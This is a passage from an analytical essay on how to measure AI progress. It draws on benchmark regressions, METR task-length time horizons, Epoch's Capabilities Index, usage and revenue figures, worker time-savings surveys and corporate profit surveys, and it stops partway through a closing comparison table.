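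Regressions seem more common among small open models. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on truthfulness, social bias and safety, using 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Of the 40 changes in score from one generation to the next, 19 (47.5%) were for the worse. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8 points, compared with the roughly 2 points the researchers would expect from chance alone.

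The gains were larger than the losses, and the scores that Fan and colleagues list rose by 2.3 points on average. Of the 20 combinations of model line and benchmark, 13 had a higher score in the third generation than in the first. Six of the 19 falls were no larger than the change expected by chance.

Truthfulness declined by an average of 3.1 points per generation, but the average is slightly positive without one step, in which Qwen fell from 51.3% to 24.7%. Gemma also lost 15 points over its three generations. Qwen's sudden fall could partly come from the test itself. The models had only 64 tokens for each answer, and one version of the questions asked them to reason before choosing a letter. A wordier model might run out of tokens before it chose, and the marking software might then pick up a letter from the reasoning. GPT-4's formatting marks caused a similar problem in 2023.

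The largest of these models has 12 billion parameters, and the researchers altered four of the five benchmarks, so we can't tell from the results how often the leading models get worse. The results do support Fan and colleagues' advice to retest each new version, because a good score for one generation often didn't carry over to the next.

### What "it still fails" can mean

In 2024, Marcus complained that models still made the errors he had warned about two years earlier. He could have meant that the error rate was unchanged, that it had fallen but not to zero, or that the old errors had become rare while people ran into new ones on harder tasks. Each claim has different implications for whether language models have become more useful.

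The share of questions that agents get wrong has clearly fallen on both of the Princeton benchmarks, so it is false to say in general that error rates haven't changed. The data support that claim only for particular abilities. On GAIA, agents have become hardly any better at recognising which of their own answers are wrong. In the results grouped by accuracy, outcome consistency is also nearly the same for the weakest and strongest agents.

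There is much better evidence that errors have become less common but haven't disappeared. The most accurate agent on GAIA still gets about one answer in five wrong, and newer customer service agents still refund the wrong amount, though they break fewer rules overall. Errors can persist even with steady progress. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the Princeton researchers expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. If they are right, cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would take as much work as cutting it from 10% to 1%.

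Counting errors can be misleading when a model starts answering questions it used to decline. Suppose an old assistant declines 30 of 100 questions, answers 55 correctly and gets 15 wrong. Its successor answers all 100 and gets 22 wrong. Users now see almost 50% more wrong answers, but the share of answers that are wrong has risen only from 21% to 22%. They also get 23 more correct answers, so whether the new assistant is more useful depends on whether they can recognise the wrong ones.

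The claim that errors have moved to harder tasks is plausible but harder to test, because a fixed benchmark keeps the tasks the same. Suppose a user's model gets 20% of requests wrong, and a new model gets only 5% of them wrong. The user starts trusting the new model with harder requests, which soon make up half of the total. If it gets 35% of the harder requests wrong, the user's overall error rate is 20% again. The user may say that nothing has improved, even though the error rate on the old work has fallen by three quarters and the model now does some new work as well.

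Earlier evidence from programming suggests that some of users' continued frustration comes from asking for more. In METR's study of maintainers, more of Claude Opus 4's rejected changes fell short only on quality, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower when Cognition made its benchmark harder. Neither METR nor Cognition tracked the same people's requests from one model to the next, so we don't know how much of the frustration this explains.

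Readers who complain that AI writing is as easy to spot as ever may likewise be noticing different habits now. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared the writing of 18 current models with text that people wrote before ChatGPT. The typical model used notorious phrases such as "delve" and "as an AI" no more often than people did, but every model used far more em dashes. The study didn't test older models, so it can't show that the phrases became rarer.

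## Task length and other capability trends

A fixed benchmark measures how many of its tasks a model can solve, so the score can't show whether a better model could also handle longer tasks. METR designed its time horizon to measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a human, usually at a 50% success rate.

### How METR builds the measure

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

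METR had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks. Each task's length was the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings. Each model attempted every task about eight times, and software marked the results.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. Its formula is equivalent to this one:

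$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time $t$. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, the model completes two-thirds of tasks that are half its horizon and one-third of tasks that are twice its horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, not how long it can keep working. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

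### From two seconds to 16 hours

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

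The figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from a January 2026 update, in which METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 196 days makes the horizon 3.6 times as long after a year, while doubling every 89 days makes it 17 times as long.

The recent rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The recent rate also covers the period when models' time horizon rose from a few minutes to an hour, and Nguyen and Fithian found that models got through much of that range unusually easily. This doesn't explain all of the speed-up, because the horizon still doubled about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past the easy range, to Claude Opus 4.5.

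The time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's timings were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates task length, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

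The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the longest tasks to its strongest professionals. They would have finished faster than other professionals would have, so METR would have underestimated how long those tasks usually take. Because it is the newer models that complete the longest tasks, METR would then have understated their progress. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

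METR warns that it can't measure horizons above 16 hours reliably with these tasks. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for five of them. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is close to or beyond the longest tested, so a few results can change the estimate a lot.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is nearly a year of progress at the fastest measured rate and about two years at the slowest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she concludes that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 was much too conservative.

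METR published new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models on work relevant to AI research. METR's update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

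### Why slightly fewer errors allow much longer tasks

METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, suggests that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. If so, a small improvement at each step could greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete.

Suppose every step must succeed, and each fails independently with probability $e$. The agent completes $n$ steps with probability $(1-e)^n$. Setting this equal to a half gives

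$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}.$$

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the number of steps:

| Chance that a step fails | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 44 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

On a benchmark of single steps, the change from the first row to the second would appear as a rise from 99% to 99.5%, which looks like a plateau. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues, makes this argument and also tests how well models carry out long sequences of simple steps when they already have the plan and all the facts. Models that hardly ever failed a single step still went wrong over long sequences. They also made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones, although models trained to reason largely avoided this. Errors are therefore not always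 independent.

Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs half of them can complete tasks as long as one that fails on 0.5%. This ability has improved. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31. The later reasoning model o1 did so in two of 32, even though its failures were on harder tasks.

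### When an even chance isn't good enough

Few people would hand over a job with a 50% chance of failure unless they could easily check the result. METR uses a 50% success rate partly because it can estimate task length at that rate with fewer tasks than it would need for a very high one. The implications for someone who needs more certainty depend on how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple answer in 2025. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Success then decays like a radioactive material, with the 50% horizon $h$ as its half-life:

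$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

In this model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. A language model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete tasks of about three hours 80% of the time, and tasks of about nine minutes 99% of the time.

All these horizons double at the same rate, so someone who needs 99% success would see the same progress as everyone else, about six doublings later. That delay is two years if the horizon doubles every four months, or three and a half years if it doubles every seven.

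METR's results only partly agree with Ord's model. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so they grew at nearly the same rate. But the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and under Ord's model they should be about three times shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. Its 50% horizon on the original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

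The likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for a model. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A mixture like this makes the success rate fall quickly at first and then slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about two hours. Its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes, or 0.18 times the 50% horizon, because it fails on many tasks in the harder half even when they are short.

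A user who can tell the kinds of task apart can do much better than these averages. In the example, the language model would complete a six-hour task of the easier kind about 80% of the time. Someone who can't tell them apart would have to keep to tasks of at most 21 minutes for the same success rate. Repeated attempts would help a lot if failures were random, as in Ord's model, but not much with tasks that the language model always fails. Learning to tell the kinds apart may be part of what long-term users mean when they say they have learned to use the models.

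The mismatch also makes it unreliable to calculate a 99% horizon from a 50% one. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's curve through the 50% and 80% points gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

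### Tidy tasks and people new to the job

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly described, unlike most real work. The people who set the human times usually knew nothing about the project beyond the instructions the agents also received. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the code.

When METR timed people on a small set of its own code changes, contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer five hours might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An employer who replaces a freelancer with an agent could therefore save far more time than an expert who uses the same agent on familiar code.

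Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. Even the messier tasks were marked automatically, however, so this result doesn't cover work whose quality only a person can judge. Under maintainers' stricter standards, for example, the horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to eight.

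METR's November results include some work of that sort. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely explanation, relayed by Newsroom America, is that developers can train models by trial and error where software can check the answer, but this is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. If that is right, the time horizon could keep doubling while a research manager saw little improvement in models' advice.

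### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A single benchmark lasts only a few years before scores get too close to the maximum. Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE, a test of language understanding, could distinguish between models for about two years and MMLU for about four. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) joins dozens of benchmarks into one scale so that progress can be followed across them. Its model has roughly this form:

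$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Each model $m$ has one capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Benchmarks from different years can share a scale because some models have scores on both older and newer ones. The capability value has no maximum, so it does not flatten as percentage scores do near 100%.

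In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. It then rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. By this measure, progress sped up in 2024 and has continued at about the same pace since.

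METR's data show a similar trend. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured. At that rate, a gain of eight points a year would mean a doubling every seven or eight months, and a gain of 15 points would mean a doubling every four months. This is some evidence that the speed-up isn't peculiar to METR's tasks, though the two measures aren't fully independent because both rely heavily on tests that software can mark.

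Individual companies can progress faster than the frontier. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own index, on which the speed-up was between 1.5 and 2.8 times, according to Infobae. METR cautions that this index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the best score on Epoch's index hasn't accelerated as much.

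An index like Epoch's is good evidence that newer models solve harder test problems, but much weaker evidence that they are more useful, because how much a one-point gain helps a user depends on whether it lets the model do that user's own tasks. The index also gives each model a single capability score, so it can't show that a model has improved at programming but not at editing prose.

Training for the tests can also inflate the score. Kaliaperumal notes that Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but only tied with two rivals on Witness, an independent puzzle test. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the effect of a jump on any one of them, but this doesn't help if developers train for most of the benchmarks in the index.

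Equal scores don't guarantee equally satisfied users. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. In an issue of a weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, Zvi called the early feedback from Astra's users unpromising, though they had only just begun to try it.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have recently begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks the companies' researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed, and the company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI reported that success rates generally increased, although people intervened in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

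Ramez Naam, a technology writer, read the same chart much less favourably. He concluded that agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that this length had hardly changed between January and July. By contrast, METR's 80% horizon had reached about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview.

Naam updated his estimates in November with newer data, putting the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates converted from benchmark scores to METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

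Some of that gap comes from using different people to measure task length. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that would take one of them 16 minutes might take METR's contractors several hours. The 5- to 18-fold difference METR found could account for much of the 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

Naam's claim of slow growth depends on the 80% bar. The November update to OpenAI's figures, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports two success rates that we can use to check this:

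| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's type of curve has two unknowns, $h$ and $\beta$, so we can fit it to these two success rates. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives the following:

| Estimated from the curve | March | October |
|---|---|---|
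| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but still failed short ones almost as often, so the curve flattened and $\beta$ fell from 1.0 to 0.66. OpenAI's and Naam's claims can therefore both be true of the same agents.

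The 80% figures are rough because they lie far outside the two ranges. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, since he had adjusted OpenAI's numbers upwards.

In OpenAI's September data, researchers also handed over longer and higher-level work as the year went on. Harder requests could keep the 80% horizon flat even while models improve, as with merge rates.

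An agent's success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. In OpenAI's November breakdown, agents working on their own succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models. They are already fairly dependable for watching an experiment overnight, but a researcher who used them to write code for running finished models would still have to take over on three in four tasks.

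## What people use and pay for

People who keep paying for a language model presumably find it useful. Records of use and payment also cover far more people than the trials of developers and consultants. But a product can gain users and revenue for years without improving.

### Users, subscribers and revenue

OpenAI has announced the number of people who use ChatGPT each week at irregular intervals since 2023. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, collects the figures:

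| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Outsiders can't check these numbers, and a person who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as one who runs agents all day. Growth has also been uneven. ChatGPT took about ten months to go from 800 million users to a billion, a mark OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). OpenAI's Adam Fry said in an interview that it then gained another 200 million in about 60 days (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI*).

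The slow stretch in user growth included the winter when many programmers reported that coding agents had improved sharply. Most of ChatGPT's users don't write software, so the number of users is a poor guide to when the models improved.

Paying customers are slightly better evidence of usefulness. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), and more than 9 million paying business users, according to IT之家. By December the two groups together exceeded 100 million, and their share of weekly users had risen from about 6.5% to about 8%. Someone who moves from a free account to a paid one has decided that the difference is worth the money, but a cheaper plan or a tighter limit on free use would also raise the share of users who pay.

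Revenue has grown even faster. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, according to Sherwood News. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, Clubic reported, which would mean both roughly tripled in those three months.

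Those figures come from the companies. The larger ones from later in 2026 come from unnamed sources and are less certain. In August, Reuters cited one source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion, less than seven weeks after The Business Times reported that it was over $40 billion. I suspect the two OpenAI figures measure different things, because the rise is so large for such a short time.

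### Growth without improvement

All of these numbers could have risen even if the models had never changed. Suppose that a product of fixed quality would suit $M$ people, that $N_t$ of them use it in year $t$, and that people mostly hear about it from existing users:

$$N_{t+1} = N_t + qN_t\left(1 - \frac{N_t}{M}\right)$$

Here $q$ sets how fast word spreads. If $M$ is a billion, $q$ is 1 and the product starts with 50 million users, the number of users rises to about 98, 185, 337, 560 and 806 million over the next five years. Each year adds more users than the year before, even though the product stays the same.

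Price cuts also raise use. Willison confirmed with OpenAI that the number of tokens developers bought from it doubled within about five weeks of GPT-4o mini's release in 2024. The new model was cheaper and smarter, so we can't tell how much of the doubling came from its quality.

Another problem with the U.S. Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses is that its question changed. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements might have answered no in October and yes in December. In *Firms using AI*, Poleg therefore plots the two wordings as separate series and warns against treating the jump between them as a rise in adoption.

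Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, based on the old wording of the survey question. Under the new wording, about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. The share stayed between 17% and 20% until early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures count every firm equally, and most firms are small. Weighted by employment, the share at the end of 2025 was 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

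Firms in the survey also report whether they expect to be using AI in six months. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were, according to a government working paper that TechInformed summarises. If that winter's new models had led many firms to adopt AI without having planned to, adoption should have exceeded the forecast by more than this.

### Choosing the newer model

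Customers' choices between old and new models are more informative. If someone switches to a newer model while the old one is still on sale for the same price or less, they must expect the new one to be better. Word of mouth can't explain the switch, because they already use language models.

Vercel, a web infrastructure company, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to models from many developers. In its data for November 2026, use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of release and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*. If use kept halving at that rate, it would be about 5% of its peak six months later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and in October it accounted for just over 14% of customers' spending, more than any other model.

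These are one company's customers, and they chose a service that makes switching easy. Some of the early peak probably comes from people trying out the new model. Valentine's team tried nearly every major release in its security scanner and found that most hardly helped.

Other customers switch much more slowly. GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests that Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) examined for March 2026, 22 months after its release. Datadog sells monitoring software, so its data come from companies with products already running. A team whose product works has little reason to risk switching, even to a better model. Vercel also ranks models by spending, while Datadog counts requests, so a cheap old model that handles many requests can rank higher in Datadog's data.

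When customers switch models, we learn which one they prefer but not by how much, since a model that was only 1% better at the same price would be worth choosing. How much extra they will pay is better evidence of that. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026, open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) processed 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but received under 4% of the spending. Tokens from the other models therefore cost at least ten times as much on average, and customers still bought more than twice as many of them. For that work, they must have thought the better answers were worth the extra money. But this compares models sold at the same time, so it doesn't show how much more useful the expensive ones have become.

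Tracking spending by customers who were already paying would also help to distinguish growth due to better models from growth due to more people using them. This spending rose sharply at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but probably in part because management had told engineers to double their output using AI.

### Time saved at work

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report how much time workers say AI saves them, using a quarterly, nationally representative survey of American adults. Workers who used generative AI in the past week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. People who don't use it count as saving no time.

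By spring 2026, AI was saving 2.17% of all working hours, up from 1.41% in late 2024. That is an increase of about half, but more people were using AI too. Dividing the hours saved by the share of workers who use AI for their job, from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, gives a rough figure for each user:

| Quarter | Workers using AI for their job | All work hours saved | Hours saved per user |
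|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 31.0% | 1.41% | 4.5% |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7% | 1.62% | 4.9% |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | 1.81% | 5.2% |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | 1.75% | 4.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | 2.00% | 4.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | 2.16% | 5.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | 2.17% | 4.8% |

The last column shows no clear trend. Throughout the period, the typical user saved about two hours in a 40-hour week. Wider adoption accounts for almost 90% of the increase in total hours saved.

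A second calculation gives the same answer. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that people used AI for 6.3% of all work hours in spring 2026, up from 4.1% at the start of the series. They therefore saved about 20 minutes per hour of AI use, and at least as much at the start.

This is some of the best evidence that gains have levelled off for ordinary workers, but it has weaknesses. The top answer is "more than 4 hours", so someone whose savings went from 5 hours a week to 15 would give the same answer both times. The answers are also guesses, and METR's first trial showed that developers could be wrong even about whether AI saved them time.

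The third weakness is that the users changed. The people who expect the largest benefit probably start first, and newcomers then pull the average down. Suppose that everyone who used AI in late 2024 still did in spring 2026, and that the newcomers saved only 3% of their hours. The original users' savings would then have risen from 4.5% to 5.6%, but the average for all users would not show that increase. The economists would need to follow the same workers over time to find out whether this happened.

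The average may also be flat because most people don't use the newest tools. A column in Business Standard cites a global survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and only 6% used agents. The columnist argues that a model can become much more powerful while most people's experience of it hardly changes. If someone still uses AI mainly to tidy up emails, a model that can work alone for hours won't save them any more time.

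### New kinds of use

New uses that older models couldn't handle would be a sign of improvement. Fry told Kantrowitz that two years earlier people came to ChatGPT mainly for help with writing and code. They have since started using it to look up people and places, and for questions about money and health that need current information. Early versions of ChatGPT had no access to information from after their training, so these uses depended on an improvement to the product, web search. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many searches as Google.

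The mix of uses can also change because the users change. Anthropic publishes a series of reports, the Economic Index, on how people use Claude. According to these reports, the ten most common tasks, most of them related to coding, fell from 24% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, while questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance became more common. Anthropic attributes this to later adopters, who use AI for a wider range of things.

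Those three months followed the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers credit with a sudden improvement. Yet PPC Land reports that the share of conversations in which people worked with Claude, rather than handing the task over, rose only from 52% to 53%. These figures are for the chat site and leave out much of the work that programmers now give to coding agents, where the change may have happened.

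The latest edition, from June 2026, uses a new method, so its task mix isn't comparable with those of earlier editions. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users for it, and roughly half said that AI could already handle at least 50% of their work tasks. The respondents already used Claude, and there was no earlier survey to compare the result with.

Revenue leaves out the value that roughly 1.1 billion people get from using ChatGPT for free. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it. One way to estimate it is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up the product for a month. If someone's answer is $30 one year and $60 the next, the product has become twice as valuable to them, even if they never pay for it.

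Surplus per user tracks usefulness better than total surplus, which also grows when more people join. The question also has to cover giving up all chatbots, because someone who could switch to an equally good free rival would want very little money for giving up ChatGPT, however useful they found it. How much of the AI industry's growth becomes real economic value is still an open question, according to Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly review of the field.

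### More agents, no more profit

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people, mostly executives and managers, in May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling its use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive.

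But only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI. The figure a year earlier was 39% (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). With roughly 1,700 respondents each year, the two-point difference could easily be chance, so it is fair to call the share flat.

A yes-or-no question can miss growth, since a company where AI's contribution rose from 1% to 4% of earnings would answer yes both times. But McKinsey also counts "high performers", respondents who attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and call its effect significant, and their share of respondents stayed at about 6%.

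Saved time raises profit only if the company uses it to cut costs or sell more. Suppose a company spends half its revenue on wages and keeps a tenth as profit. If its staff save 2.2% of their hours and it cuts its wage bill by the same proportion, its profit rises by 11%. If the staff spend those hours on things that customers don't pay for, profit doesn't change. Few companies have made such cuts so far. Only 14% of respondents reported that AI had reduced their workforce over the past year, whereas 32% had expected it to.

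Tinkoff and colleagues mostly blame the way companies organise work. Nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. This fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that faster coding led to few extra software releases because people still had to do the later stages. But there were only 92 high performers, and a company that already profits from AI may find it easier to justify a redesign. McKinsey also has a financial interest in this explanation, because it sells advice on redesigning companies.

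Running costs are another explanation for flat earnings. One respondent in five said these costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, though 60% still expected to invest more in the coming year. AI can also create work, which offsets some of the savings elsewhere. Fortune reports that the time people spent on some tasks rose by as much as 346% with AI tools. Competition may also lead firms to pass the gains on to customers. If every accountancy firm works faster and cuts its fees, clients benefit but the firms' profits stay the same. In that case, we could infer little about usefulness from flat earnings.

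### Are users the bottleneck?

Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, argues that models can do far more than most people use them for. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument earlier. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* describes this argument as the industry's new story.

Both companies have an interest in this claim. If customers see no benefit, it implies that the fault lies with the customers, not the product. It also helps sell the next product. OpenAI plans to close the gap with a personal assistant and a platform for automating office work, and was reportedly considering subscriptions that cost up to $20,000 a month.

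Independent evidence supports part of the claim. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that some workers use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference, but people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Merali's office experiment also supports the claim, because people with the strongest models handed in worse work than those models had produced alone.

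Yet a model is less useful if people need six months to learn to use it, or have to check every answer because they can't tell which are wrong, whether the fault lies with the model or the user. More training for users wouldn't obviously help the programmer who often found it harder to explain a job to a coding assistant than to do it.

Some limits on AI use have little to do with how capable the models are. One forecast based on the type of work expected 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants to use AI, but only 16.8% do. The St. Louis Fed economists point out that people in such jobs handle sensitive records, for which privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter a great deal. A better model might make fewer errors, but it won't help a secretary who isn't allowed to give it patients' records.

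## Why the measurements disagree

Each of the eight bodies of evidence holds a different set of things fixed, and most also differ in who does the judging and what unit they use. Two trends can therefore disagree even if they reflect the same progress in the models.

| Evidence | What stayed fixed | Who judged | Unit | Period | How progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' testimony | Very little, except for users who retried the same tasks | The users themselves | Impressions and guessed speed-ups | 2019–2026 | Flat for some, a sudden jump for others |
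| Blind votes | Pairs of unchanged models | Visitors to Arena | Share of votes rejecting both answers | 2023–2024 | Satisfaction flat while the models improved |
| Maintainers' reviews | Tasks, harness and reviewers | Four maintainers | Share of tasks with an acceptable change | Models from June 2024 to September 2025 | Rising, but too few models to show a shape |
| Productivity trials | Developers or tasks, depending on the trial | Mostly developers timing themselves | Change in working time | 2025–2026 | Improving, with no clear shape |
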